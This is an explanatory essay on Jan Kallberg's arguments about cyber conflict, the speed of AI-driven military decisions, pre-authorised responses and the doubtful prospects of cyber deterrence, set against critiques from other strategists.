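# Jan Kallberg on artificial intelligence, cyber deterrence and military decisions

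## Kallberg's work and his four premises about cyber conflict

Jan Kallberg is a political scientist who writes on cyber conflict, in which states use computer networks to spy on, disrupt or damage one another. He argues that such conflict will move too fast for human commanders to direct it as it happens. He doubts that states can deter cyberattacks, and suspects that researchers believe in cyber deterrence partly because they want it to exist. He also holds that cyberattacks decide a conflict only when they destabilise the target country's institutions. Much of this rests on a short list of features of cyberspace that he and Thomas Cook published in 2017.

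### Career and outlets

Kallberg holds a law degree from Stockholm University, and a master's degree in political science and a doctorate in public affairs from the University of Texas at Dallas. According to his George Washington University faculty page (*Jan Kallberg*), he worked at a cyber operations laboratory in Dallas and as an assistant professor at Arkansas Tech University before West Point, and has taught part-time at George Washington since 2013. Some of his work draws on his legal training. In *The Second Amendment and Cyber Weapons*, Kallberg (2018) argued that individual Americans can claim a constitutional right to own military-grade hacking tools, but that large multinational companies cannot.

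By 2018 his papers listed him at the Army Cyber Institute and the Department of Social Sciences at the US Military Academy, both at West Point. A biographical note from January 2021 lists him as a research scientist at the institute, an assistant professor at the academy and managing editor of *The Cyber Defense Review*, which West Point Press describes as an open-access, peer-reviewed journal. He was still a research scientist at the institute in July 2022 but later left that post, probably by mid-2024. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, has an author page that lists his essays up to July 2024 and describes him as a non-resident senior fellow at CEPA and a non-resident fellow at the institute. George Washington University now describes him as a former research scientist.

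The Army Cyber Institute is the US Army's centre for cyber research, advice and education, and is part of West Point's department of electrical engineering and computer science. Its mandate is to study the Army's most pressing cyber problems and to pass knowledge between the military, universities, industry and other parts of government.

Kallberg's texts range from short opinion pieces for C4ISRNET and Defense One, two American defence news sites, to longer journal articles with references. In *Solorigate attack*, which C4ISRNET labelled "Opinion", Kallberg (2021) argued against the research on cyber deterrence in under 800 words. The essay listed on Defense One's *Jan Kallberg*, the site's archive of his work, is about the risk that American soldiers could again become prisoners of war, not about computers. His journal article with Cook is five pages long and appeared in *IEEE Access*,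 a peer-reviewed engineering journal.

Kallberg also posted notes on arXiv, a server for papers that need not have passed peer review. In *Supremacy by Accelerated Warfare through the Comprehension Barrier and Beyond*, Kallberg (2018) introduced the Comprehension Barrier, his name for the pace of engagement beyond which the slower side no longer understands what is happening. He closed by calling the ideas a research note still under development, meant to draw comments, so they should not be judged as a finished theory.

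The Solorigate essay and the arXiv note both carry a disclaimer that the views are the author's and do not reflect the official policy or position of the institute, the academy or the Defense Department. In *Revisiting Strategic Cyberwar Theory*, Kallberg (2020) added the Department of the Army to that list and stated that he wrote the paper as part of his official duties.

### Deterrence, the OODA loop and pre-authorisation

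Cyber deterrence means keeping an adversary from launching cyberattacks by making it expect retaliation or failure. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation, as when a nuclear power promises to answer a nuclear strike in kind. Deterrence by denial makes an attack unlikely to succeed. For example, an air force may keep its bombers at home if it expects to lose them to dense air defences. For computer networks, denial mostly means making systems hard to break into. The Strategy Bridge's *Re-envisioning the Cyber Domain for Deterrence* offers Estonia's online government system as a model.

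The OODA loop is a model of decision-making in combat by John Boyd, a US Air Force officer. A fighter pilot spots an aircraft (observe), works out whose it is and where it is heading (orient), picks a manoeuvre (decide) and flies it (act), then looks again. In the popular reading, which *OODA Loops in Cyberspace A New Cyber Defense Model* takes from the Boyd scholar Frans Osinga, the side that completes the loop faster succeeds. Kallberg uses the model in much the same way.

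Pre-authorisation is permission given in advance to respond to a defined kind of attack without asking a commander again. A captain who sets a ship's Phalanx gun to fire automatically has pre-authorised it to shoot at incoming missiles. White (2026), of the US Army War College, lists the gun among systems that already predict a threat's path and fire without a human decision in between; the commander sets the conditions beforehand.

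Kallberg has applied the idea to alliances. In *Sharing Cyber Capabilities within the Alliance*, written with Stephen Hamilton, Kallberg and Arnold (2022) proposed that friendly states agree before a war which cyber weapons they will give each other. In their example, state X promises state Y tools against air defences, up to level 5 for expected effect and level 3 for the risk of uncontrolled spread. When war comes, Y asks for help and X immediately delivers its best tool within those limits. They thought that asking for voluntary help after the fighting had begun would take days or even weeks.

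### The four premises

Kallberg and Cook (2017), in *The Unfitness of Traditional Military Thinking in Cyber*, named four features that undermine traditional strategy in cyberspace. The parties are anonymous. Terrain and targets lack object permanence, meaning they do not reliably stay where they were last seen. Attackers have little or no way to measure their results. Computers act on each other at computational speed, which is too fast for human deliberation. Kallberg and Cook argue that commanders who rely on old habits in such a conflict will misjudge their own abilities beforehand and leave an opening for strategic surprise.

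In his 2020 paper, Kallberg contrasted his four premises with a Napoleonic battlefield, where he said none of these difficulties existed. This overstates the contrast, which is better described as one of degree. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist whose world Kallberg has in mind, fought in those wars and wrote at length about how unreliable a commander's information is.

Cyber conflict does not necessarily need a theory of its own. *Kinetic and Cyber*, a 2015 comparison of physical and digital operations, lists anonymity first among the attacker's advantages, yet expects lessons from physical operations to help with many of the difficulties of digital ones. The fullest recent reply is *The Missing Grammar of Cyber Operations* (2026), by Cardon, a retired general who once led Army Cyber Command, and Harry, a former National Security Agency official. They argue that the familiar concepts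 of terrain, manoeuvre and tempo still apply, provided that commanders translate them properly. Their essay, a "senior leader perspective" in the journal that Kallberg used to manage, relies more on concepts and the war in Ukraine than on new data, but it bears directly on three of the four premises.

### Anonymity

In Kallberg's example, a general looks across the field and can tell the British line in red from the French Guards in blue. War has been declared, and each side knows who the other is and what it has done before. The defender of a network, by contrast, may see only traffic from hijacked machines. The OODA loop then takes in wrong or partial facts at its first step, observe.

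When Kallberg and Cook wrote, the premise was already weak as a claim about what states can find out. In March 2014 *The New York Times*, citing confidential US government sources, attributed an intrusion into Ukrainian government systems, code-named Snake, to Russian actors. Rosenzweig (2016), in *The Reality of Cyber Conflict*, presented the case as fairly typical. Attribution has since extended to individual companies. In January 2025 an Atlantic Council fellow discussed in the press a named Beijing firm with links to the Flax Typhoon attacks. In open war, as in Ukraine since 2022, the main enemy is already known.

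Only a narrower claim about timing holds up. Identifying the attacker weeks later is soon enough for sanctions or an indictment, but too late to help a commander who has to respond within the hour.

### Object permanence

Object permanence is a term from child psychology for the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. In Kallberg's example, a general can plan on a map in the evening, march, and find the roads and hills where he expected them the next day. On a network, an administrator may have fixed the vulnerability or moved the server overnight. Kallberg reasons that manoeuvre, which means moving to a better position, becomes irrelevant without stable positions. This also disrupts the orient step of Boyd's OODA loop, so Kallberg expects "permanent disorientation" where Boyd's pilot would re-orient.

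Later research supports part of this. *Cyber C2* (2024), on command and control in cyberspace, reports that defensive teams rarely find a network in its nominal configuration and have to explore it by forming and testing hypotheses. But this exploration is still orientation, although it is slower than working from a map and requires the network to stay stable long enough for operators to become familiar with it.

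Cardon and Harry would say that Kallberg is looking at the wrong terrain. They start from something the adversary needs to do, such as mobilise its army, then trace the processes behind it, and only then look at the machines. Mobilisation depends on personnel databases, transport schedules, fuel distribution, and the suppliers and clerks who keep these running. An army's way of distributing fuel is much harder to replace than a server, which can vanish overnight. Manoeuvre in this terrain means taking positions that leave the commander more choices, such as a second way in if the defenders find the first. They grant that the attack changes the terrain, because defenders who notice it reset passwords and patch the flaw.

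Kallberg's own writing raises another difficulty for him. His strategic cyberwar theory, which describes how cyberattacks could bring down a state's institutions, requires the attacker to map those institutions beforehand, and he expects success partly because likely adversaries are slow to patch their networks. If an attacker can map targets before a war and still hit them during it, those targets are fairly permanent.

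### Measurable results

Kallberg says that cyber operations lack feedback about their results, and a strategy in which each move depends on the outcome of the last cannot proceed without it. In a conventional battle, a general can see the enemy line break and decide whether to send in his reserves, though this example is not Kallberg's. Without such feedback, the OODA loop breaks between acting and observing again.

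Cardon and Harry agree with much of the complaint. They write that cyber forces tend to report what they did (access gained, malware deployed) as though it were an effect on the enemy. In their terms, an action is what the attacker does, such as sending a deceptive email; a task is what the system undergoes, such as the loss of a password; and an effect is a change in what the adversary can do, such as a delayed decision. Knocking a public website offline is visible but often trivial, while altered data in a logistics system may go unseen and still force the enemy to check every shipment by hand during a critical phase. A commander can learn from this what to measure but not how to measure it, and Cardon and Harry list the misreading of technical indicators as a risk in its own right.

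Outsiders can judge the results of a whole campaign. Russia opened its 2022 invasion of Ukraine with data-destroying malware and an attack on the Viasat KA-SAT satellite network. Cardon and Harry assess that these operations caused friction and disrupted services, but did not collapse Ukrainian command and control or paralyse mobilisation. That assessment comes four years later, however, and Kallberg's general needs his answer the same afternoon. The premise has held up better than the claims about anonymity and object permanence.

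### Computational speed

Kallberg claims that computers at war do not engage at human speed, and that future engagements will leave no room for real-time human leadership. That removes the decide step or moves it to before the fight, in the form of pre-authorisation. His text only implies the contrast with Napoleonic armies, which moved at the pace of marching men and mounted couriers and so left a general time to think.

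One objection is that a fast exploit can be part of a slow operation. *Conceptualization and cases of study on cyber operations against the sustainability* (2021) quotes Schulze, who points out that tactical cyber operations take long planning and development and need lasting covert access to the target, whereas a conventional weapon has to be aimed only once. Malware that runs in milliseconds may take months to prepare, which gives a commander time to make many decisions. Cardon and Harry distinguish speed from tempo, by which they mean the choice of when to strike, when to wait and when to save an access for later, given how fast the other side adapts.

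Kallberg opposed immediate counterstrikes in a commentary summarised on *Jan Kallberg*, his author page at the Indian defence institute IDSA. He argued that a society that at first stays passive can learn from the attacks, repair its defences and gain an advantage over time. This is hard to reconcile with the premise that strategic leaders have no time at all, unless that premise covers only the exchange itself, not the wider conflict.

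A slow attack can also wreck a decision cycle. A 2018 article from NDU Press, the publisher of the US National Defense University, describes a hypothetical force in which 10 percent of orders are false and the enemy has altered 5 percent of intelligence reports. Even if they arrived slowly, a handful of false messages would be enough to make soldiers doubt the rest.

These objections draw on operations that people planned and largely ran by hand, while Kallberg's premise is a forecast. He said other strategists were leaving out artificial intelligence combined with the automated harvesting of vulnerabilities. If software does the months of preparation as well as the final strike, the time that Schulze, Cardon and Harry count on begins to shrink.

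## Speed, AI and the human commander

Before he had a theory of speed, Kallberg (2015), then at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned in *The time to act is before the attack* against assuming that anyone can lead a cyber defence during an attack. He argued that an attacker may plan for years and then have automated software run a massive number of exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) within minutes. By the time a minister or general reacts, the attack has already happened. Leaders can therefore do the most good beforehand, by setting rules of engagement, spreading knowledge and having programmers build systems that keep working when damaged.

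Three years later, in a 2018 note on accelerated warfare, Kallberg looked at the same speed from the attacker's side and presented it as a way to win. He described accelerated warfare as a set of concepts under development.

### How the faster side wins

Kallberg begins by doubting that a state can reach supremacy in cyberspace by accumulating technical capacity and new ways to attack. He does not defend this premise, although the rest of his argument depends on it. He proposes that a state use time instead, speeding up its engagements until the enemy can no longer pick targets, act precisely or understand what is happening. At that point the state crosses the Comprehension Barrier. The speed required depends on one side's abilities, technical maturity and institutions and on the other side's weaknesses, so a pace that confuses one opponent may not confuse another.

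Past the barrier, the slower side loses its OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). It cannot observe anything accurately, has no targets to orient towards and lacks the information to decide, and its actions have no effect on events. Kallberg wants to remove the opponent's loop altogether, whereas commanders traditionally tried to get inside it by acting so quickly that the opponent kept responding to a situation that had already changed.

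The faster side keeps its own loop and sees the landscape as though the war were proceeding normally. Kallberg calls this condition the Zero Domain because it contains zero opponents. One side alone decides when, where and how to attack, and the other cannot hit back. He thinks a country could reach the Zero Domain by speeding up on its own, without the two sides first exchanging attacks. It would lose that position if it could not keep up its pace, because the slower side's loop would return. The idea is still rough. In the same paragraph, Kallberg describes the Zero Domain as a cyber form of anti-access and area denial (keeping an enemy out of a region or hampering it inside) and denies that it is either.

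He also writes that human deliberation is the first of the slower side's defences to fail, followed by pre-authorisation and then machine learning. He gives no times and no reason for this order, but the different delays involved would explain it. A commander has to hear the news, deliberate and issue an order. Pre-authorisation removes the need to deliberate, but someone still has to recognise the attack as one of the defined kinds and carry out the plan. Software that learns could do both by itself and perhaps adapt to an attack that nobody had listed.

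Kallberg argues that rigid organisations struggle to speed up, so an adversary with a culture of fear and a strict command structure may lose to a more agile opponent with less technical ability. He gives no example, but a plausible reason is that officers who expect punishment for a wrong decision pass it up to their superiors, and each step takes time. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* similarly suggests that Western militaries may be well placed to use AI because they have long decentralised their decisions. However, a fearful organisation can still build fast software, and once somebody has launched an automated attack, hesitant officers no longer slow it down.

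Kallberg's argument has a problem, because the faster side's commanders are human too. His 2020 paper ruled out real-time human leadership for both sides. If he was right, no commander can follow the exchange beyond the barrier, and the faster side's software operates in the Zero Domain without any human understanding of the fight. The 2018 note requires the faster side to break through "with maintained control", yet Kallberg also expects acceleration to strain command and make the fighting less restrained before the breakthrough. He does not explain how the faster side would keep control. Perhaps its leaders could choose the targets in advance and study the results afterwards at their own pace, since nobody could interrupt them. Their advantage would then come from preparation and the initiative, and hardly at all from understanding the fight as it happened.

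### A worked example

In an invented example, an automated attack on a port's scheduling system takes 2 minutes to do its damage. The commander responsible for the port needs 30 minutes to receive a report, weigh it and give an order. A pre-authorised response takes 3 minutes, because a duty officer has to confirm that the attack fits the agreed definition and then run the agreed steps. An automated defence takes 10 seconds. The commander's order therefore comes 28 minutes too late and the pre-authorised response finishes 1 minute too late, while the automated defence finishes 110 seconds before the damage is done.

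As the attack gets shorter, the three responses fail in the order Kallberg describes. An attack that lasts an hour leaves time for all three. If it lasts 10 minutes, the commander is too late. At 2 minutes the duty officer is also too late, and at 5 seconds the automated defence fails as well.

The attacker could also get past the automated defence with a method it does not recognise. Such an attack could take a week rather than ten seconds and still succeed. This complicates the Comprehension Barrier, which Kallberg defines by pace, since newness alone may keep a defender from understanding a slow attack.

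The example also ends after 2 minutes, but a war would continue. A commander who is too late to save the scheduling system would still have to decide whether to divert ships, which records to restore first and whether to retaliate, and 30 minutes may be quick enough for those decisions.

### What Kallberg would hand to machines

In 2015, Kallberg expected cyber defence to depend on AI that could assess an attack, act and limit the damage at computational speed. His 2020 C4ISRNET article, *In an evaporating OODA loop, time is of the essence*, recommended pre-authorisation for the time being. His precedent is the early Cold War, when intercontinental missiles cut the time planners had to react from days to minutes. He concedes that the comparison works only to a degree, since a network's defenders might have to prepare for hundreds of scenarios and would need to choose among them.

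He then gives two reasons to distrust his own remedy. First, defenders build scenarios from their own picture of their systems, so they leave out weaknesses they don't know about. They can start from attacks that others have suffered, but those cover only the past. Second, attackers can probe a network around the clock and use machine learning to work out what triggers the prepared response, then avoid it. In the port example, an attacker who had done this would need no extra speed. Kallberg had seen the same danger for AI defences in 2015, when he wrote that the artificial intelligence "becomes tangible stupidity" once an adversary has reverse-engineered it.

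His 2020 advice seems to conflict with the 2018 note, in which pre-authorisation is the second defence to fail. The two are compatible if nobody had yet come close to the Comprehension Barrier, and in 2020 he did write that AI was not ready to take over decisions. For the near future, he proposed that AI carry out the tactical moves in a rapid engagement while people kept the operational decisions, to preserve control, intent and a view of the larger picture.

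Elsewhere he was warier of the information AI would give those people. In *The risks of over-reliance on quantifiable data* (C4ISRNET, 2018), Kallberg argued that AI depends on what people choose to measure, and that they tend to measure whatever is easy to count. One of his examples is the body counts kept by American commanders in Vietnam. When the retired general Kinnard later surveyed fellow generals who had served there, only 2 percent saw any value in the practice. Kallberg's other example is Germany in 1939, whose leaders measured how fast Britain and France could mobilise and concluded that the two would not fight over Poland. The figures were accurate about readiness but did not measure the will to fight. He called data collection the weakest link in machine-supported decisions.

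An enemy can also corrupt the data. Kallberg (2020) argued in *For ethical artificial intelligence, security is pivotal* that the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) all depend on nobody having tampered with the system. His example is software that identifies targets in images or video. If an adversary compromises it, the army may waste weapons on false targets and reveal its own positions in the process. Where no ground troops can inspect the results, the operators might not find out for weeks. Leaving the final decision to a conscientious officer does not solve this, because the officer relies on what the system shows.

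Both essays give reasons to doubt the 2018 note. A side whose AI measures the wrong things, or whose sensors the enemy has corrupted, can be faster than its opponent and still understand less.

### Orientation against pace

James Johnson builds a fuller version of this objection from Boyd's own work. His *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) distinguishes the simple four-step loop of popular use from the one Boyd drew in his last presentation, *The Essence of Winning and Losing*. The emphasis on speed suits Boyd's starting point. He first developed the idea from dogfights between jets and then spent two decades broadening it, according to HCSS (2025), a Dutch think tank. In the later version everything depends on orientation, the mix of culture, experience and new information through which a person makes sense of events. Orientation determines what a commander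 notices as well as what he decides. Kallberg's note cites the same presentation, but only for the idea of getting inside an opponent's loop.

Johnson concludes that AI cannot reliably replace people in this work, or even safely complement them. Automation helps when the information is good and the judgement required is precise and fairly predictable. Both conditions are rare in war because the enemy reacts. If Kallberg is right that opponents in cyberspace are anonymous and the terrain keeps shifting, then cyberspace is an especially bad case for automation, because the information is poor and a fast machine will only act on it sooner.

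Johnson also rejects the kind of boundary that Kallberg drew in 2020, between machines at the tactical level and people above them. He argues that confining AI to tactical tasks will do little to contain its strategic effects. For example, an automated defence might disable a hijacked server in a neutral country that turns out to run a hospital's records. A tactical action that took a second would then have caused a diplomatic crisis. Johnson also cites the sociologist Charles Perrow on systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that a fault in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in. Their complexity calls for decisions by people on the spot, while the tight coupling calls for central control, and no organisation can fully provide both. Johnson counts machine-learning algorithms among the tightly coupled systems. A state that accelerated towards the Zero Domain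 would also speed up its own mistakes.

The part of Johnson's argument that rests on what machines cannot do is weaker now than it was in 2022. JAPCC's *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* notes that, even before the latest models, some researchers expected AI to take over part of orientation by combining huge and disparate sources of information, but it cautions that such forecasts can be vague or too optimistic. The part about intent and responsibility has held up better, because software may recognise an unfamiliar intrusion and still lack information about whether the government would rather lose a database than start a war.

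Other writers accept that human judgement has value but doubt that people can exercise it in time. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, published an essay on whether people might make machine-speed systems work worse. A decision depends on the circumstances as well as the quality of the mind making it, and an AI-run chain from finding a target to striking it may create circumstances in which people decide badly. This is a reason to move human judgement earlier, as pre-authorisation does.

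In the model White describes, the system acts as soon as its confidence in a prediction crosses a preset threshold. The side that predicts better wins, whereas in Boyd's contest the winner was the side that went through its decision cycle faster. An adversary could probe this threshold, as Kallberg feared would happen with pre-authorised responses. A fast system with a predictable trigger may therefore be easier to beat than a slower one that people can still overrule.

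### What speed costs the attacker

Kallberg's opening premise, that speed matters more than extra capability, looks doubtful. Cardon and Harry point out that a cyberattack often uses up the access that made it possible, because it alerts the defenders and exposes the attacker's tools. An attacker who strikes too quickly or too often can therefore run out of ways in. To stay ahead at high speed, a state would need either a large stock of unused accesses or a way to find new ones about as fast as it uses them up. Both are forms of the capability that Kallberg set aside. He comes close to acknowledging this in 2020, when he faults other strategists for ignoring AI combined with the automated harvesting of vulnerabilities.

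How long such finding takes is disputed. Neslony (2026), in *Cyber Operations Aren't Slow*, attributes cyber operations' reputation for slowness to slow thinking. Schulze's point about long planning and lasting covert access suggests that the operations themselves take time.

AI that found flaws quickly and cheaply would address only part of Schulze's objection. An attacker could then risk losing one access, because another would be easier to find. But the attacker would still have to stay hidden for months while defenders searched for intruders, and finding flaws faster would not shorten that time.

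Defenders can use AI as well, and some writers expect them to gain more from it than attackers because they have an enormous amount of data about their own systems. According to Modern War Institute's *Advantage Defense*, the US military's network generates billions of events a day, far too many for human analysts, which makes it well suited to machine learning and language models. Federal Times' *What the future of artificial intelligence means for cybersecurity* reported in 2018 that Alexander Kott, chief scientist at the Army Research Laboratory, predicted that relying on human cyber defenders would become untenable and that intelligent machines would probably become the main cyber fighters, though he judged the AI of the time inadequate for the job.

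Whether attackers or defenders benefit more from AI probably depends on what happens after it finds a flaw. An attacker needs only one that works, while a defender may find the same flaw first and still have to test a patch, schedule an outage and install the fix on thousands of machines, some of which belong to other people. If those steps stay at human pace, faster discovery favours the attacker, and Kallberg's concern about time applies to patching too.

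### What the US Army automates

US Army Cyber Command, which defends the Army's networks, has so far automated the search for threats and left the response to soldiers. *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026), a story the command itself published in June, describes two tools that work on Gabriel Nimbus, the Army's platform for collecting network data. NimbusAI, which the command calls an intelligent workflow engine, alerts analysts to threats. GuardianGPT lets soldiers ask questions about the data in ordinary language. Together they turn raw network data into briefings for commanders. Captain Ryan Brown, who works on the platform, told Garrett that one analyst could now do the work of many.

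In Brown's account, software takes over the soldier's job of searching data for threats. The soldier assesses each threat the software identifies and decides how best to intercept it. AI thus does most of the observing and some of the orienting, while people still make the decisions. This is more cautious than Kallberg's 2020 proposal, in which AI would also have carried out the tactical moves.

The Army gains time this way, but only up to a point. The Cipher Brief's *The limits of human oversight at machine speed*, an opinion piece close to Kallberg's position, argues that as long as a person makes the decision, the cycle runs at human speed, however good the supporting tools are. Garrett gives no response times. If tools of this kind cut the port commander's response time from 30 minutes to 5, the commander would be in time for the 10-minute attack but still too late for the 2-minute one.

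## Whether cyberattacks can be deterred

A defender who cannot stop an attack in time can still try to discourage the attacker beforehand. Kallberg doubts that researchers understand how to do this in cyberspace. His main evidence is Solorigate, an intrusion through network software made by SolarWinds. The US government disclosed the intrusion in December 2020. Dockx writes in *Russia's SolarWinds Hack* that it compromised agencies including the Pentagon and the State Department and was one of the largest breaches in American history.

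### The Solorigate essay

Kallberg published his C4ISRNET essay in January 2021, within weeks of the disclosure. He infers from the size and scope of the breach that the attacker was not deterred. He asks why cyber deterrence gets so much attention if it does not change what adversaries do, and suggests, "Maybe it is because we want it to exist." Confirmation bias leads people who hope for a silver bullet against cyberattacks to welcome any paper that promises one.

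Kallberg estimated that researchers had published at least a few hundred papers on cyber deterrence. Many of these papers apply models from political science, criminology or behavioural science that were not designed for cyberspace. He does not rule out that the models are relevant, but he refuses to assume it.

Kallberg gives three explanations for the mismatch. Few university researchers have military experience. Agencies that pay for models of cyber deterrence already assume that it exists, so nobody starts research that would challenge the assumption. The armed forces also keep their cyber operations secret, with good reason, so civilians rely on company white papers, the press and commentators. He proposes either concentrating the research in university groups that already know military cyber operations well, or having the defence establishment work with many more universities.

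In *Cyber Deterrence Revisited*, Soesanto (2022) searched the academic database JSTOR and found 759 publications on cyber deterrence in 2018, the peak year, and 368 in 2021. The true numbers are probably lower, because his search also caught texts that merely contain the words "cyber" and "deterrence". Like Kallberg, he blames borrowed models and secrecy for the lack of progress. But he thinks military leaders do not know whether cyber deterrence works either, because the operators have the technical expertise. If he is right, researchers with military experience would help only if they had worked as operators.

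Kallberg's claim about funding is the weakest of the three. Pijpers and Arnold (2025), in *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence*, cite several examples of sceptical research, including Fischerkeller and Harknett's 2017 article *Deterrence Is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace*. The fall in publications after 2018 is also odd if belief in deterrence attracted so much funding. Perhaps interest moved elsewhere, since Soesanto links part of the decline to persistent engagement, the idea of constantly confronting adversaries in cyberspace, which US Cyber Command essentially adopted in 2018. Concentrating the research in a few groups could even make the bias worse, because those groups would depend on the same agencies for money.

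If Kallberg is right about all three causes, the research is a poor guide to cyber operations, but deterrence may still be possible, since people can believe something true for bad reasons. He mostly argues only that the research is a poor guide, and he has proposed a form of deterrence himself. His IDSA author page lists a commentary on humanitarian cyber operations, in which democracies would gather evidence inside states that abuse or fail to protect their citizens. Its title names deterrence as one of the aims.

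### What an attacker expects to pay

Deterrence theorists commonly compare the cost an attacker expects with the gain. Kallberg does not use this condition, but it helps to show what each of his arguments affects. A threat of punishment deters an attack when:

chance of attribution × chance of retaliation × cost of retaliation > gain from the attack

The chance of retaliation here means the chance that the victim strikes back once it has identified the attacker. The attacker estimates all four numbers. For example, it might expect a 0.5 chance of being identified, a 0.2 chance of retaliation if identified, and a gain of 10. It would then expect retaliation one time in ten, so the loss from retaliation would have to exceed 100 to deter it.

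If attackers are anonymous, as Kallberg assumes, their attacks are harder to attribute. In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks*, the economist Sandeep Baliga uses this difficulty to explain why the United States did not retaliate for Titan Rain, a breach in which hackers stole Army helicopter specifications and schematics for a NASA Mars orbiter. Experts suspected the Chinese government but could not be certain.

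Guessing who launched a cyberattack weakens deterrence. Alexander Wolitzky, an economist at MIT, told SciTechDaily that if the United States instinctively retaliated against Russia and China after every cyberattack, North Korea and Iran could attack with impunity. They would almost never be blamed, so American threats would not deter them. He and his colleagues recommend retaliating selectively and on better information.

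Even a government that knows who attacked it may decide not to respond. Soesanto describes a 2011 Pentagon war game in which the red team launched cyberattacks before any conventional fighting. The blue team's defence lead saw no need to retaliate because the attacks did not risk nuclear war. If the red team had expected this, it could have put the chance of retaliation at almost zero.

The condition also shows why proportional retaliation deters poorly. If the attacker's loss from retaliation is about equal to its gain, the expected loss in the example is 1, against a gain of 10. Even certain retaliation would only cancel the gain. Proportionality in law usually concerns the harm to the victim, which may be much larger than the attacker's gain, but a government that responds to the theft of a database by stealing a similar one will deter few attackers.

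### Counterstrikes and patience

In *The Flaw of Immediate Cyber Counter Strikes*, Kallberg and Burk (2017) propose that a society under cyberattack at first absorb the attacks and learn from them, while preparing stronger counterstrikes for when it has the advantage. They argue that striking back at once leads to a tit-for-tat game with no decisive or deterrent outcome. Their abstract does not distinguish between spying and sabotage.

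Waiting to retaliate gives a defender time to improve its defences, which reduces the gain from the next attack, and to prepare a stronger counterstrike, which increases the harm from retaliation. But an attacker who sees no response may conclude that none will ever come. If waiting doubles the harm from retaliation from 100 to 200 but halves the attacker's estimate of its probability from 0.2 to 0.1, the attacker's expected loss is still 20. Waiting therefore strengthens deterrence by punishment only if attackers believe that the retaliation will come.

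In *The long-term cost of cyber overreaction* (Defense News, 2021), Kallberg denied that he was advocating passivity and gave a further reason for restraint: each reaction shows an adversary what the defender can do, how it does it and which actions it has pre-authorised. Over many reactions, the adversary builds a clear picture and can copy the methods. He suggested that commanders weigh the defensive gain of each response against the secrets and future options it gives away.

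There is good evidence that the targets of cyberattacks learn from them. Pijpers and Arnold point to Stuxnet, the malware attributed to the United States and Israel that hit Iran's nuclear enrichment plant at Natanz. The attack did not deter Iran, which improved its own cyber forces and attacked both countries. Other attackers could also modify and reuse the published code. After Israel used data-wiping malware against Iran's oil sector in 2012, Iran used wiping malware against Saudi Arabia's.

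Exposure had a similar effect on the Iranian hacking group OilRig. In 2019 somebody, perhaps the CIA, leaked its tools and list of victims. Soesanto reports that the group reused some of the old tools, built many new ones and, within about a year, became the first publicly known group to hide its traffic in a newer internet protocol. The leak probably made its members miserable for a while, but it also forced them to innovate.

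Kallberg's appeal to game theory is less convincing. In game theory, tit-for-tat is a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It won Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980 because opponents did better by cooperating with it, so proportional responses are not indecisive in every game. But tit-for-tat works badly when players misread each other's moves, since one mistake can start a long cycle of retaliation. Such mistakes are common in cyber conflict, so Kallberg may be right about the outcome there.

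Some victims also cannot wait. Jay Kesan and Carol Hayes separated counterstrikes meant to punish from "mitigative" ones meant to limit the damage, according to the University of Illinois's *Active self-defense strategy best deterrent against cyber-attacks* (2011). They wanted mitigative counterstrikes to protect banks, utilities and emergency services. A power company cannot just study an attack while its control room is shutting down, and disabling the server that directs the attack may be worth revealing a tool. Kallberg and Burk's argument is much stronger against revenge than against this kind of self-defence.

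Ukraine comes closest to a test of whether a society can absorb cyberattacks. Wilde, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, describes nearly a decade of disruptive Russian cyberattacks and information operations that failed to wear down Ukraine's popular and political will before the 2022 invasion. That fits Kallberg and Burk's expectation that the attacked side can withstand the attacks. But this resilience did not deter Russia, which kept attacking and then invaded. Soesanto similarly argues that a network that absorbs an attack may discourage an adversary from trying again, but is unlikely to deter the theft of sensitive data, temporary disruption or a campaign of physical destruction.

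### Espionage and the Solorigate case

The obvious objection to Kallberg's use of Solorigate is that it was espionage. According to a 2021 article in Responsible Statecraft, calling it a "cyberattack" dangerously confuses spying with sabotage, a deliberate attempt to damage infrastructure. States have always spied on each other, and governments rarely claim that threats can stop it. Dockx reports that cyber experts considered even President Biden's response, expanded sanctions and an announced cyber operation, out of proportion to a targeted spying campaign.

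Kallberg's best reply is that a defender cannot easily tell espionage from preparation for an attack while the intruder is still inside. In their introduction to *Bye bye, cyber Pearl Harbor* (Kallberg, 2021), his editors at The CyberWire noted that someone could have used the SolarWinds access to stage attacks with physical effects on critical infrastructure. A threat that doesn't keep intruders out has therefore failed in an important way.

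But this reply also helps the other side. If the intruders could have sabotaged the networks but chose only to read them, they may have feared retaliation, or they may equally have wanted only information. Experts interpreted the SolarWinds intrusion differently at the time. Jensen, Valeriano and Montgomery (2020), in *The Strategic Implications of SolarWinds*, took it as support for "layered" cyber deterrence, which relies heavily on denial. Borghard (2021), in *Punitive Response to SolarWinds Would Be Misplaced, But Cyber Deterrence Still Matters*, thought retaliation was unlikely to change Russia's calculation in this case but defended cyber deterrence as a policy.

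A single failure is also weak evidence of how often deterrence works. If ten governments consider an attack and deterrence stops nine of them, outsiders see only the one attack.

### Attacks that never happened

Successful deterrence is hard to measure because nobody can count the attacks it prevented. Pijpers and Arnold call this the prevention paradox. It is at least as much a problem for people who believe cyberattacks can be deterred as it is for Kallberg. Some researchers have taken the absence of cyberattacks severe enough to count as armed attacks as a sign that deterrence works. Soesanto objects that a state may hold back because it fears retaliation, because it has other reasons to avoid a conflict, or for neither reason. Without evidence about why the state held back, the absence of such attacks doesn't show whether deterrence worked.

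A better test is whether attackers change their behaviour after a government punishes them. On this test, Soesanto's review supports Kallberg more strongly than Solorigate does. By 2022 the US Treasury had placed cyber-related sanctions on nearly 200 people and companies from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, but none of the four countries had discernibly reduced its activity against the United States. In its cyber strategy that year, the British government admitted that its approach did not yet seem to have "fundamentally altered the risk calculus for attackers". US Cyber Command disrupted a Russian troll farm in 2018 and the Trickbot criminal network in 2020, and both recovered.

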